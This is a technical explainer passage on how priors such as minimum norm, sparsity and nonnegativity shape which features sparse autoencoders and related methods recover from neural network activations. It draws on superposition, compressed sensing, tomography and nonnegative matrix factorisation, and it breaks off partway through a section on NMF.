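# Priors in feature recovery: how far the features found in a neural network come from the method

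## Background: more features than measurements

Feature recovery is the attempt to find out which properties of an input a trained neural network represents internally. A researcher feeds text or images through the network, records the numbers it computes, and tries to describe them in terms a person can understand, such as whether a passage is in French or mentions a dog. Many current methods look for far more properties than there are numbers to read them from, so infinitely many descriptions fit the numbers equally well. To pick one, a method needs a prior, which is an assumption, made before the measurement, about what the answer looks like. The choice of prior can determine which properties the researcher finds.

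A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list on. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer then produces one list of numbers per token, called an activation vector. The vector's length, k, is the number of dimensions of the layer. Anyone with a copy of the network can record activation vectors exactly, for as much text as they like, but the vectors aren't labelled with what they mean.

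### Features as directions

Some of the single numbers in an activation vector, called neurons, have one clear meaning. A neuron might rise when the text is in French and do nothing otherwise. Many others respond to several unrelated things, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. The paper works instead from the hypothesis that a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a direction in the k-dimensional space of activation vectors. This direction is a fixed pattern of k numbers, which the network adds to the activation vector in proportion to the strength of the feature. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the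 list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen".

With n features of strengths x₁ to xₙ and directions w₁ to wₙ, the activation vector is

y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ, or in short y = Wx,

where the matrix W, the dictionary, has the n directions as its columns. If n is no larger than k, all the directions can be perpendicular to one another, and a simple projection reads off each strength without disturbance from the rest. Superposition is the case where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that n is larger than k and the directions have to overlap.

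Earlier papers had speculated that a layer might represent more features than it has dimensions, but Elhage and colleagues were the first to state the idea fully and give a reason why a network might do this. A k-dimensional space has room for only k perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with k. Using these directions causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, works through a small case with five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, projecting onto one of them gives 1.31, and the extra 0.31 comes from its neighbour. Errors of this kind arise only when overlapping features are active on the same input. Most properties of text are absent from most text, so these errors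 are infrequent, and a nonlinear function can remove some of the remaining interference. A layer with a little interference can therefore represent many more features than a layer with none.

The evidence in *Toy Models of Superposition* comes from networks small enough to inspect completely. Elhage and colleagues generated artificial feature values, each one zero with a set probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. A matrix W compressed the n values, x, into fewer dimensions, and the network was trained to rebuild them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a list of learned offsets. Errors counted for more on features designated as more important. With five features, two dimensions and every feature usually active, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature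 was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions. The demonstration is clean because the experimenters made the features and could check the result against them. Real networks come with no such list of features, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise.

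### Aliasing

A form of the counting problem also arises in digital sound recording. A digital recorder stores a sound as samples, its values at regular intervals. *Lecture 6* of a course on signal analysis (Hasegawa-Johnson, 2022) gives the example of two pure tones, at 10,000 and 6,000 cycles per second, both sampled 16,000 times a second. Sample number t is cos(5πt/4) for the higher tone and cos(3πt/4) for the lower one. The two angles add up to 2πt, a whole number of turns, so their cosines are equal. The samples therefore match at every t, and recording for longer doesn't help distinguish the tones.

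When two different signals produce the same measurements, it is called aliasing. Other tones also give the same samples here, including those at 22,000 and 26,000 cycles per second, because adding any multiple of the sampling rate to a frequency leaves the samples unchanged. InformIT's *Understanding Digital Signal Processing* states that no stored sequence can represent one and only one sine wave "without additional information".

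A loudspeaker still plays a single tone. Playback equipment reconstructs only frequencies below half the sampling rate, here 8,000 cycles per second, so a listener hears 6,000 whichever of the two tones was in the room. This restriction to low frequencies is a prior. It is a good one if the engineer filtered out everything above 8,000 before recording. Without that filter, a tone at 10,000 plays back as a clean tone at 6,000, and no one can detect the error from the samples.

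In y = Wx, the activation vector y corresponds to the samples and the feature strengths x to the sound. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example with two features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension, so that y = x₁ − x₂. The layer produces 0 both when neither feature is active and when both are active at strength 1. It produces 1 for strengths (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) and so on. In general, if changing the feature strengths by v leaves the output the same, so that W(x + v) = Wx, then Wv = 0 and x and x + v are aliases. All such changes v form the null space of W. With n features and k measurements, the null space has at least n − k dimensions, so aliases exist whenever n is larger than k, and no decoding method can distinguish them using only the activation vector.

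A method can still do well if it makes a correct assumption about which feature strengths occur in practice. Suppose that each of the two features is independently active at strength 1 with probability p, and otherwise absent. A simple rule is to read a positive y as feature 1, a negative y as feature 2 and zero as neither. This rule fails only when both features are active, which happens for one input in ten thousand at p = 1/100 and one in four at p = 1/2, since the probability is p². The rule's accuracy therefore depends on how often the features occur together, even when the dictionary stays the same. The common priors correspond to different assumptions about which solutions are typical. Minimum norm picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares, sparsity picks the one with the fewest active features, and nonnegativity excludes any solution with a feature below zero.

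### The sparse autoencoder

So far W was given, but Levine points out that a trained network's weights come with no list of feature directions. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, assumes a known dictionary. An interpretability researcher has to infer both the dictionary and the feature strengths from activation vectors alone. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild the large network's activation vectors. It processes each activation vector y as follows.

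1. The encoder computes one number for each of the SAE's units by weighting the entries of y, adding them up and adding an offset: a = W_enc y + b_enc.
2. An activation rule sets most of these numbers to zero. What remains is the list z.
3. The decoder holds one direction per unit. It scales each direction by the unit's value in z, adds the results and adds an offset, which gives the reconstruction ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec.
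4. During training, an optimiser adjusts all these weights to lower ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, averaged over many activation vectors. The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the absolute values in z and so puts a price on activity, with the experimenter choosing the price λ.

The columns of W_dec are then estimates of the feature directions, and z is an estimate of x. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "latents" for the SAE's units and "features" for whatever the language model itself represents. The distinction matters because a latent may not match a feature.

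SAEs differ mainly in step 2. Four rules are common:

- ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone, so the penalty has to keep the number of active latents down.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and passes larger ones through at full size.
- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values on each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, which fixes the average number of active latents while letting single inputs use more or fewer.

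Each of these rules contains an assumption about features. TopK assumes that every token has the same number of active features, while BatchTopK assumes this only on average. The penalty usually used with ReLU rewards small values, and Shi and colleagues describe how it pushes the reported strengths below the level that would reconstruct best. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, also treats the rules as differing assumptions about inputs, geometry and how often features occur. It stresses that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular underlying structure is a separate matter. The objective has no term for the features of the large network because nobody knows them.

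Gemma-2-2B is an open language model with 26 layers and roughly two billion weights. At layer 12 it produces 2,304 numbers per token (*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, 2026). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the same layer, which makes 32 unknowns for every measurement. Even with the right dictionary, the null space would have at least 71,424 dimensions. More text does not improve the ratio of unknowns to measurements, because each new token adds 2,304 measurements and 73,728 unknown strengths. It does help with the dictionary, which all tokens share.

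Sparsity makes the task look feasible. Korznikov and colleagues set their SAEs to use between 80 and 320 latents per token on average. At 160, about one latent in 460 is active. The hard part is identifying those 160, because once they are known, 2,304 measurements would normally be more than enough to determine their strengths.

The experimenter chooses the factor of 32; 16 and 64 are also common. Other groups have trained SAEs with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the latter ever became active. Shi and colleagues warn against reading such figures as counts of features. The case for having more latents than dimensions rests on superposition, which is disputed in real language models. Neurons can respond to several unrelated properties for other reasons, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds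 that a model's own neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents.

### Three sources of a reported feature

Early SAEs trained on small language models had some latents that were active on DNA sequences and others on legal terminology. The natural reading of a legal latent is that the model learned during training to represent legal language as a direction in its activation space, and that the SAE found this direction.

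A feature could also come from the text. Legal passages share a vocabulary, and similar inputs tend to produce similar activation vectors, even in a network that has learned nothing about the law. An SAE trained on those vectors could pick out the cluster they form. The experimenter also chooses the text. Korznikov and colleagues ran OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, through Gemma-2-2B, while *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses activation vectors from the same layer but a different collection, the Pile.

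An SAE's prior is that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions with nonnegative strengths. Its design permits no other description, so it will return such a sum whether or not the network composed the vector that way, just as the loudspeaker plays a tone below 8,000 Hz for any recording.

How much of a reported feature comes from the trained model, how much from the text run through it, and how much from the method's prior? Levine asks more narrowly whether an SAE recovers features that the network uses or imposes new coordinates that only make the activation vectors easier to describe. Mathematically, if the feature strengths are exactly sparse and the features occur in varied enough combinations, the activation vectors determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its columns. The prior is then correct, so the method's dependence on it does no harm. Levine adds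 that the features of a language model do not meet these conditions because they tend to occur together.

The remaining option is to test the method's contribution by experiment. A researcher can change the activation rule while keeping the model and the text the same. If a latent then vanishes, the rule helped produce it. A researcher can also keep the rule and the text and replace the model's weights with random numbers. If the latent appears just as readily, it is poor evidence of anything the model learned.

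## Three features from two measurements: what each prior returns

A layer with two dimensions and three features is small enough to solve by hand, and minimum norm, sparsity and nonnegativity already disagree about it. Let the feature directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation vector is then

y = (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃).

For example, feature 1 might stand for French text, feature 2 for legal text, and feature 3, whose direction is halfway between the other two, for a mention of the Napoleonic Code.

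Suppose a researcher records y = (1, 1). Lowering x₁ and x₂ by some amount and raising x₃ by the same amount leaves y unchanged, so every solution has the form (1 − t, 1 − t, t). The sum of squares, 2(1 − t)² + t², is smallest at t = 2/3, so minimum norm returns (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), with all three features partly active. Sparsity returns (0, 0, 1), the only solution with a single active feature. Nonnegativity allows every t from 0 to 1, which includes both of these answers and (1, 1, 0).

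For y = (1, 0) the solutions are (1 − t, −t, t). Feature 2 is negative when t > 0 and feature 3 is negative when t < 0, so nonnegativity alone leaves only (1, 0, 0). Minimum norm returns (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), which includes a negative amount of legal text. The table adds two more activation vectors, where sparsity means the L1 problem explained below.

| y | All solutions | Minimum norm | Sparsity (L1) | Nonnegativity |
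|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1 − t, 1 − t, t) | (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | (0, 0, 1) | any t from 0 to 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1 − t, −t, t) | (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) | (1, 0, 0) | only (1, 0, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (2 − t, 1 − t, t) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | any t from 0 to 1 |
| (1, −1) | (1 − t, −1 − t, t) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | no solution |

Now suppose the text was a French contract that never mentions the Code, so the true strengths were (1, 1, 0). The layer produces (1, 1), and the sparsity prior returns (0, 0, 1), which is wrong about all three features. W maps both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to exactly (1, 1), so the reconstruction error is zero for both the right answer and the wrong one.

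### The formulas

Minimum norm has a closed formula. If the rows of W are linearly independent, the solution with the smallest sum of squares is

x̂ = W⁺y, with W⁺ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. In the example its rows are (2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 1/3), and multiplying W⁺ by y gives the values in the table's minimum norm column.

Sparsity in the literal sense means minimising the number of nonzero entries of x subject to Wx = y. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, describe this as a combinatorial problem. A direct search has to try sets of active features one by one, and there are about 10⁴⁹⁴ ways to choose 160 active latents out of 73,728. The usual substitute is the L1 problem:

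minimise |x₁| + … + |xₙ| subject to Wx = y.

This problem is convex, so standard algorithms solve it quickly. L1 doesn't always rank solutions the way a count of active features does. For y = (2, 1), the solutions (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 2) tie on that count, with two active features each. Their absolute values add up to 3, 2 and 3, so minimizing L1 gives (1, 0, 1).

The SAE training objective is a softer version that accepts some reconstruction error to get a smaller L1 total. With y = (1, 1) and an L1 penalty weight of λ = 0.4, the best answer is (0, 0, 0.9), whereas (0, 0, 1) would fit exactly. An SAE also has to compute x with the same encoder for every input, so it may miss even this optimum.

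Nonnegative least squares minimises ‖y − Wx‖² subject to every xᵢ ≥ 0. When exact nonnegative solutions exist, they all attain the minimum of zero. Otherwise, the method returns the nearest fit, which for y = (1, −1) is x = (1, 0, 0), with a squared error of 1.

Minimum norm and L1 also depend on the lengths of the directions. If the third direction had length 1, like the other two, minimum norm would attribute half of y = (1, 1) to feature 3 instead of two-thirds. SAE training needs a rule about length, because otherwise it could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling the length of every direction and halving every strength. One solution is to hold every direction at length 1, as Dorrell (2026) explains in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*.

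### How much of a feature minimum norm returns

Substituting y = Wx into the pseudoinverse formula gives x̂ = Px, where P = W⁺W is an n-by-n matrix. Its diagonal entry Pᵢᵢ is the share of feature i's true strength that ends up in the estimate for feature i. The other entries in the row are leakage from other features. In the example,

x̂₁ = (2/3)x₁ − (1/3)x₂ + (1/3)x₃.

P is a projection onto a k-dimensional space, so its diagonal entries add up to k and the average share is k/n, whatever the directions are. In the example, the recovered share of each feature's own value is 2/3. With 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 latents, the average is 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

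Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, state a matching result for the error. If the entries of W are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, the expected squared error of the minimum-norm estimate is a fraction 1 − k/n of the squared length of x. This fraction is the same for every x, sparse or not. When k/n is 1/32, it is about 97 per cent, barely better than the 100 per cent error from reporting zero for every feature.

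Minimum norm recovers x exactly if x is perpendicular to the null space, which is why it finds (1, 0, 1) in the third row of the table. Few vectors meet this condition when the null space takes up 31 of every 32 dimensions.

### Priors as probability distributions

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a probability distribution over the unknowns, here the feature strengths. If the measurement is exact, Bayes' rule assigns zero probability to every x that does not fit y and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The most probable x that remains is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

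A Gaussian prior has a density proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2σ²), which is highest where the sum of squares is lowest, so its MAP estimate is the minimum norm solution. A Laplace (double-exponential) prior has a density proportional to exp(−‖x‖₁/b), and its MAP estimate is the L1 solution. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017) gives both correspondences for penalised regression. A nonnegativity constraint corresponds to a prior with zero density wherever a feature is negative.

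Nonnegativity rules out negative strengths but does not fix the probability density over the remaining values, so choosing a density adds information. *Constraints versus Priors*, a paper on the two main schools of statistics, gives simple examples of supposedly uninformative distributions that are extremely informative. The same happens here. For y = (1, 1), nonnegativity allows any t from 0 to 1. Spreading the probability evenly over nonnegative strengths gives an average of (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), although neither the data nor the constraint favours that answer.

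Using an L1 penalty doesn't commit a researcher to the belief that the strengths have a Laplace distribution, and a wrong prior can still lead to a good answer. For a Laplace prior with b = 1, cut off below zero, and y = (1, 1), the most probable solution (the MAP estimate) is (0, 0, 1), but the average over all solutions, weighted by their probability, is about (0.42, 0.42, 0.58). The MAP estimate has two strengths of exactly zero, even though a Laplace distribution is continuous and gives that value probability zero. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) makes the general point that MAP solutions do not follow the distribution of the prior behind them.

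Gribonval and colleagues show that L1 does badly on Laplace data. They compared minimum norm with an idealised sparse method that knows in advance which entries of x are largest. When the strengths are independent draws from a Laplace distribution and there are fewer than about 15 measurements per 100 unknowns, minimum norm has the smaller error. Typical Laplace vectors have too much of their total in medium-sized entries. L1 succeeds when most entries are zero, or when a few are so large that the rest hardly matter. For strengths with infinite variance, L1's relative error tends to zero as the problem grows, at any fixed ratio of measurements to unknowns. So the case for L1 in a language model depends on most features being absent from most tokens, not on the shape of the Laplace curve.

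### What the data settle without a prior

Recovery needs a prior because aliases produce the same y. Any rule that turns y into a single answer is right for at most one of them. A rule that gets (0, 0, 1) right has to get (1, 1, 0) wrong, and nothing in y favours either. Even the pseudoinverse relies on a prior, because it sets the null-space part of x to zero.

The argument is sound, but it covers only rules that return one value for each feature. Some combinations of features have the same value in every solution. In the example, y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − x₂, so a recording of (1, 1) means that features 1 and 2 are equally strong, whatever the prior. The data determine a weighted sum of features exactly when it is also a weighted sum of the measurements. *Comparing hard and soft prior bounds in geophysical inverse problems* treats this as the one exception to the need for prior information. The data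 do not determine any of the three strengths individually, because the null-space direction (−1, −1, 1) changes all of them.

A researcher can also report the whole set of solutions. For y = (2, 1) and nonnegative strengths, x₁ lies between 1 and 2, while x₂ and x₃ lie between 0 and 1. Feature 1 is therefore active in every solution, which is enough to tell whether the text is in French. This approach still assumes nonnegativity, but it doesn't need a rule for choosing one solution.

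Cover (2001), in *Image reconstruction without prior information*, proposes designing reconstruction methods to conserve the information in the data instead of adding to it. The pseudoinverse fits this description, since multiplying W⁺y by W gives back y. On this view, (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) is three mixed readings, the first of which is the weighted sum for x̂₁ above. Each reading is correct for any true x, but it would be a mistake to take the first one for the strength of feature 1.

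Measurements can also show that some priors are false. They can't do this for the minimum norm prior, because every activation vector has a minimum norm solution. They can for nonnegativity, since (1, −1) has no nonnegative solution. They can also rule out a given level of sparsity. If only one feature is active, y must lie on one of three lines in the plane, and (2, 1) lies on none of them, so at least two features were active. In general, s features can produce only an s-dimensional slice of the k-dimensional space. There are finitely many such slices, and if s is less than k, together they fill none of the space's volume, so a typical y has no solution with fewer than k active features. If a fixed dictionary gave exact solutions with 160 active features for activation vectors of length 2,304, this would therefore be strong evidence about the layer.

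This test is much weaker with real SAEs. They leave some reconstruction error, so someone has to decide how much error counts as a failure. Training also adjusts the dictionary to make the sparse fit as good as possible.

### When a sparse answer is unique

Compressed sensing has several conditions that guarantee a unique sparse solution, all of which assume that W is known. The most basic one uses the spark of W, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Elad (2019), in *Sparse and Redundant Representation Modeling of Signals*, credits the definition to his 2002 work with David Donoho. In the example, any two directions are independent, but the first two add up to the third, so the spark is 3.

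Suppose two different solutions each have at most s active features. Their difference lies in the null space and has at most 2s nonzero entries, so some group of 2s or fewer columns is linearly dependent. If the spark is larger than 2s, no such group exists, and at most one solution has s or fewer active features.

With a spark of 3, the theorem applies to s = 1, so (0, 0, 1) is the only solution for y = (1, 1) with one active feature. The true strengths may still have been (1, 1, 0), because the theorem doesn't rule out denser solutions. The researcher therefore still has to assume that the true strengths are sparse enough for the theorem to apply.

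Any k + 1 columns of length k are dependent, so the spark is at most k + 1. Almost every matrix reaches this maximum, which in 2,304 dimensions would be enough for up to 1,152 active features. But a trained network's directions are not random, and one small dependent group is enough to lower the spark. Elad gives an example in four dimensions, where four perpendicular directions and the sum of two of them have a spark of 3. Checking a large dictionary is also impractical. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that deciding whether a matrix satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard.

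Coherence is easier to compute than the spark. When all directions are scaled to length 1, the coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. Let v be a nonzero null-space vector with p nonzero entries, of which vᵢ is the largest in size. The directions weighted by v sum to zero, so their inner products with wᵢ also sum to zero, and the p − 1 terms other than vᵢ must add up to −vᵢ. Each of those terms is at most μ|vᵢ| in size, so μ(p − 1) ≥ 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a solution with s active features is the sparsest one if μ(2s − 1) < 1.

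*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the looser condition μ(s − 1) < 1, but this guarantees only that any s columns are linearly independent. The example meets this condition for s = 2, since μ = 0.71, yet (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) produce the same y.

Coherence gives a weak guarantee for large dictionaries. The Welch bound implies that any 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.0205. The condition then covers at most 24 active features, far fewer than the 80 to 320 latents per token in the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues. Sparse solutions may still be unique at those levels, but the coherence condition doesn't guarantee it.

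The restricted isometry property requires W to preserve the lengths of sparse vectors approximately. For every x with at most 2s active features,

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖².

If δ is below 1, no such x except zero is in the null space, and solutions with s active features are unique. If δ is small enough, the L1 problem finds them, and small noise in y causes only a small error in x. Random matrices have this property with high probability once k exceeds a constant times s log(n/s). For a Gaussian W, Gribonval and colleagues put the number of measurements needed at about 2e·s·ln(n/s). With 160 active features out of 73,728, that is about 5,300, more than twice what the layer has. Recovering most sparse vectors instead of all of them takes fewer measurements, a distinction that *How little data is enough?*, a study of X-ray imaging, takes from Donoho and Jared Tanner.

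Nonnegativity can also single out one answer without any penalty. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010) show in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* that every nonnegative x with at most s active features is the only nonnegative solution for its y if and only if every nonzero vector in the null space has at least s + 1 positive and s + 1 negative entries. Moving along the null space then always pushes some inactive feature below zero. The condition requires at least 2s + 1 measurements. In the example, the null-space direction (−1, −1, 1) has only one positive entry, so the guarantee fails for s = 1. The vector (1, 0, 0) is still the only nonnegative solution for its y, but (0, 0, 1) is not.

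Whether nonnegativity makes a solution unique depends on the dictionary's directions. If some nonnegative combination of them cancels out, adding any amount of it to a nonnegative solution gives another, so no nonnegative solution is unique. With random Gaussian directions and k below n/2, such a combination almost certainly exists when n is large, so nonnegativity alone would not give a unique solution at 32 latents per dimension. Wang, Xu and Tang prove that matrices of random zeros and ones with one extra row of ones do allow unique nonnegative solutions at any fixed ratio of k to n, and that the permitted number of active features grows in proportion to n.

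### When the dictionary is unknown too

An SAE has to find W as well as x, which creates a new ambiguity. For any invertible matrix Q,

Wx = (WQ)(Q⁻¹x),

so the dictionary WQ with strengths Q⁻¹x fits every activation vector just as well as the original. This is true even when n = k and the null space contains only zero.

Minimum norm cannot resolve the ambiguity, because if Q is a rotation, Q⁻¹x has the same sum of squares as x. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), whose sum of squares is still 1. Sparsity distinguishes the two vectors, because the rotation raises the number of active features from one to two and the L1 norm from 1 to 1.41.

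Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which sparsity determines the dictionary. Suppose that W satisfies the spark condition for s active features and that the activation vectors come from s + 1 random strength vectors for every possible set of s features. Then, with probability one, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces them with at most s active features per vector is W up to order and scale, and the strengths are unique up to the same changes. The theorem places no other condition on the competing dictionary or on how it was found.

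The case s = 1 shows why this works. In the example, the three features acting one at a time produce points on three different lines through the origin. A dictionary of three directions that explains each point with one active feature needs a direction along each line, so it must match the original. For larger s, the points from one set of features fill an s-dimensional slice. With enough points per slice, a competing dictionary must contain directions that span the same slice. The slices intersect in smaller ones, down to the lines of the individual features.

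The dictionary must also be the right size, which nobody knows for a language model. With as many directions as there are activation vectors, every vector could have its own direction and a single active feature, and the result would be perfectly sparse but useless. Garfinkle and Hillar extend the theorem to noisy data, where the error in the directions is proportional to the noise. They also extend it to dictionaries that are somewhat too large, but the guarantee may then cover only some of the directions.

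Garfinkle and Hillar also show that the data need not contain every set of features. For each feature, the sets that contain it must have no other feature in common. For example, if one set contains French and law and another contains French and cooking, French is the only feature in both. Under this weaker condition, the dictionary can be identifiable even if it fails the spark condition and some activation vectors therefore have more than one sparse explanation.

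Features that always occur with others break the condition, and sparsity can then select the wrong dictionary. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and only two features, in directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Half of the inputs have feature 1 alone and half have both, so the layer produces (1, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. The true dictionary reproduces these outputs with an average L1 total of 1.5. A dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) also reproduces them exactly, with an average of 1.21. Its second latent stands for both features together, and no latent stands for feature 2.

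Dorrell shows that, in general, under the L1 objective with nonnegative strengths, no optimal feature is active only when another is. If feature 1 stood for legal text and feature 2 for French contract law, an optimal SAE could not have latents that match both. Their absence would result from the objective and would not be evidence about the network.

Even where the theorem applies, Hillar and Sommer's construction needs more samples than anyone could collect. For 160 active features out of 73,728, it needs about 10⁴⁹⁶ activation vectors. Fewer would probably be enough, since their paper cites computer experiments with moderate compression that succeeded with less data than the estimates require. The theorem also covers only solutions that fit perfectly, and training may not find one. In an artificial test by Wang, Quach and colleagues where the spark condition almost certainly held, ordinary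 SAEs found directions whose cosine similarity to the true ones averaged only 0.48.

### The measured part and the supplied part

Medical imaging has the same problem with a known W. In tomography a computer works out an image of the inside of the body from indirect measurements, often fewer than there are pixels. A reconstruction method fills the gap with a prior, and a bad prior can add a structure that the patient doesn't have. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, separate such structures from other errors by splitting the image into two parts. In the notation used here,

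x = W⁺Wx + (I − W⁺W)x,

where I is the identity matrix. The W⁺Wx term is the measured part, which exact data determine. The other term is the null-space part, which has no effect on the data.

In the example, the sparse answer's error is entirely in the null-space part, which the prior supplied. For y = (1, 1), every solution has the same measured part, (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). The null-space part is (−1/3, −1/3, 1/3) in the sparse answer (0, 0, 1) and (2/3, 2/3, −2/3) in the truth (1, 1, 0).

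Real measurements contain noise, and some patterns in the image affect them so weakly that the noise drowns them. Bhadra and colleagues allow for this by moving such patterns to the null-space part. They then compare each part of the reconstruction with a different reference:

- The measured part should agree with the pseudoinverse solution, which anyone can compute from the data. Checking it does not require the true image.
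- The null-space part should agree with the null-space part of the true image. This check is possible only in tests where the experimenter has the true image.

Bhadra and colleagues simulated a simplified MRI scanner that recorded a third of the usual measurements, then compared three reconstruction methods. The first was a neural network whose prior came from training on 2,500 images of adult brains. The second penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, and the third restricted the image to what an untrained network can produce. On new adult images, the trained network made visibly smaller null-space errors than the other two methods. On images of children from an epilepsy surgery dataset, its errors were about as large as theirs, and it produced false structures. In one adult image, all three methods showed a false structure caused by simulated scanner noise. It appeared in the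 ordinary error map but not in the null-space map, so comparing the two maps could distinguish noise from a bad prior.

Only the check on the measured part works for a language model, and an SAE's reconstruction error already measures much the same thing. The check on the null-space part needs the true feature strengths, which are known only in artificial tests.

The split also needs the true W. An engineer knows the scanner's matrix because people designed the scanner. An interpretability researcher has only the SAE's decoder, and training set its directions under the same prior whose effect the split is supposed to measure. For the two features that occur together, both dictionaries are square and invertible, so with either one the null-space part is zero and the strengths appear to come entirely from the data. But for y = (1, 1), the true dictionary gives strengths of (1, 1) and the sparser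 one gives (0, 1.41).

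## Nonnegativity: parts of faces and one-sided features

In 1999 Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung published an experiment in *Nature* in which three methods, each with its own constraint, produced three different kinds of component from the same face photographs. They used 2,429 frontal views, aligned by hand on a grid of 19 by 19 pixels. Each image is a list of 361 brightness values, which takes the place of the activation vector y. Each method fitted 49 component images (the columns of W) and 49 strengths per face (the entries of x) so that Wx was close to y.

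- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires perpendicular components but allows negative numbers in both W and x. It returned patterns covering the entire face, some of which looked like distorted faces.
- Vector quantisation allows one active component per image, always at strength 1, which is sparsity taken to its limit. It returned prototypes, each of them a whole face.
- Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both W and x. It returned parts of faces, such as mouths and noses, in several positions and shapes.

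The nonnegativity constraint matters here because the dictionary W is unknown, and many pairs of W and x fit the images equally well. NMF allows only pairs with no negative entries in either W or x. If W were known, it would normally have no null space, because there are fewer components than pixels, and the constraint would not be needed to determine x.

The algorithm starts from random positive numbers and alternates between improving x and improving W. The update for the strength of component j is

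xⱼ ← xⱼ · Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ · yᵢ/(Wx)ᵢ.

Each ratio compares the true brightness of pixel i with its brightness in the reconstruction. The entries of each component add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of these ratios over the pixels that component j covers. If the reconstruction is too dark there, the average is above 1 and the strength goes up. The update for W works the same way, with a sum over faces instead of pixels. Both updates only multiply by nonnegative numbers, so no entry can become negative, and an entry that reaches zero stays there. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, prove that updates of this kind converge steadily for two measures of error, including squared error.

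### Why forbidding subtraction favours parts

Suppose one component brightens the eyes, nose and mouth together. PCA can use it for a face with the same eyes and a different mouth, because another component can subtract the unwanted mouth. In NMF, no component can remove what another has added. An exact fit requires xⱼWᵢⱼ ≤ yᵢ at every pixel, so a component is usable only if the image is bright everywhere the component is. A component that covers one eye meets this condition for many more faces than one that covers a whole face.

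The condition is strictest where a pixel is exactly zero, because every component covering that pixel must then be switched off. Some of the zeros in the face data came from how the images were prepared. Lee and Seung rescaled each image to have a mean brightness and standard deviation of 0.25, then clipped the values to between 0 and 1. Any pixel more than one standard deviation darker than the image's mean became exactly zero.

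Word counts are mostly zeros even without any preparation, since most words are absent from most documents. The same algorithm grouped related words into 200 topics when applied to word counts from 30,991 encyclopedia articles. It placed "lead" in one topic with "copper" and "steel" and in another with "rules" and "law".

### When the parts are the right ones

Lee and Seung did not claim that nonnegativity is enough to find parts in any set of images. In a 2003 conference paper, *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden asked when the factorisation is unique and when it is correct. They treat each image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. The nonnegative combinations of the components form a cone in this space. A factorisation is a cone that contains all the images and lies within the region where no pixel is negative.

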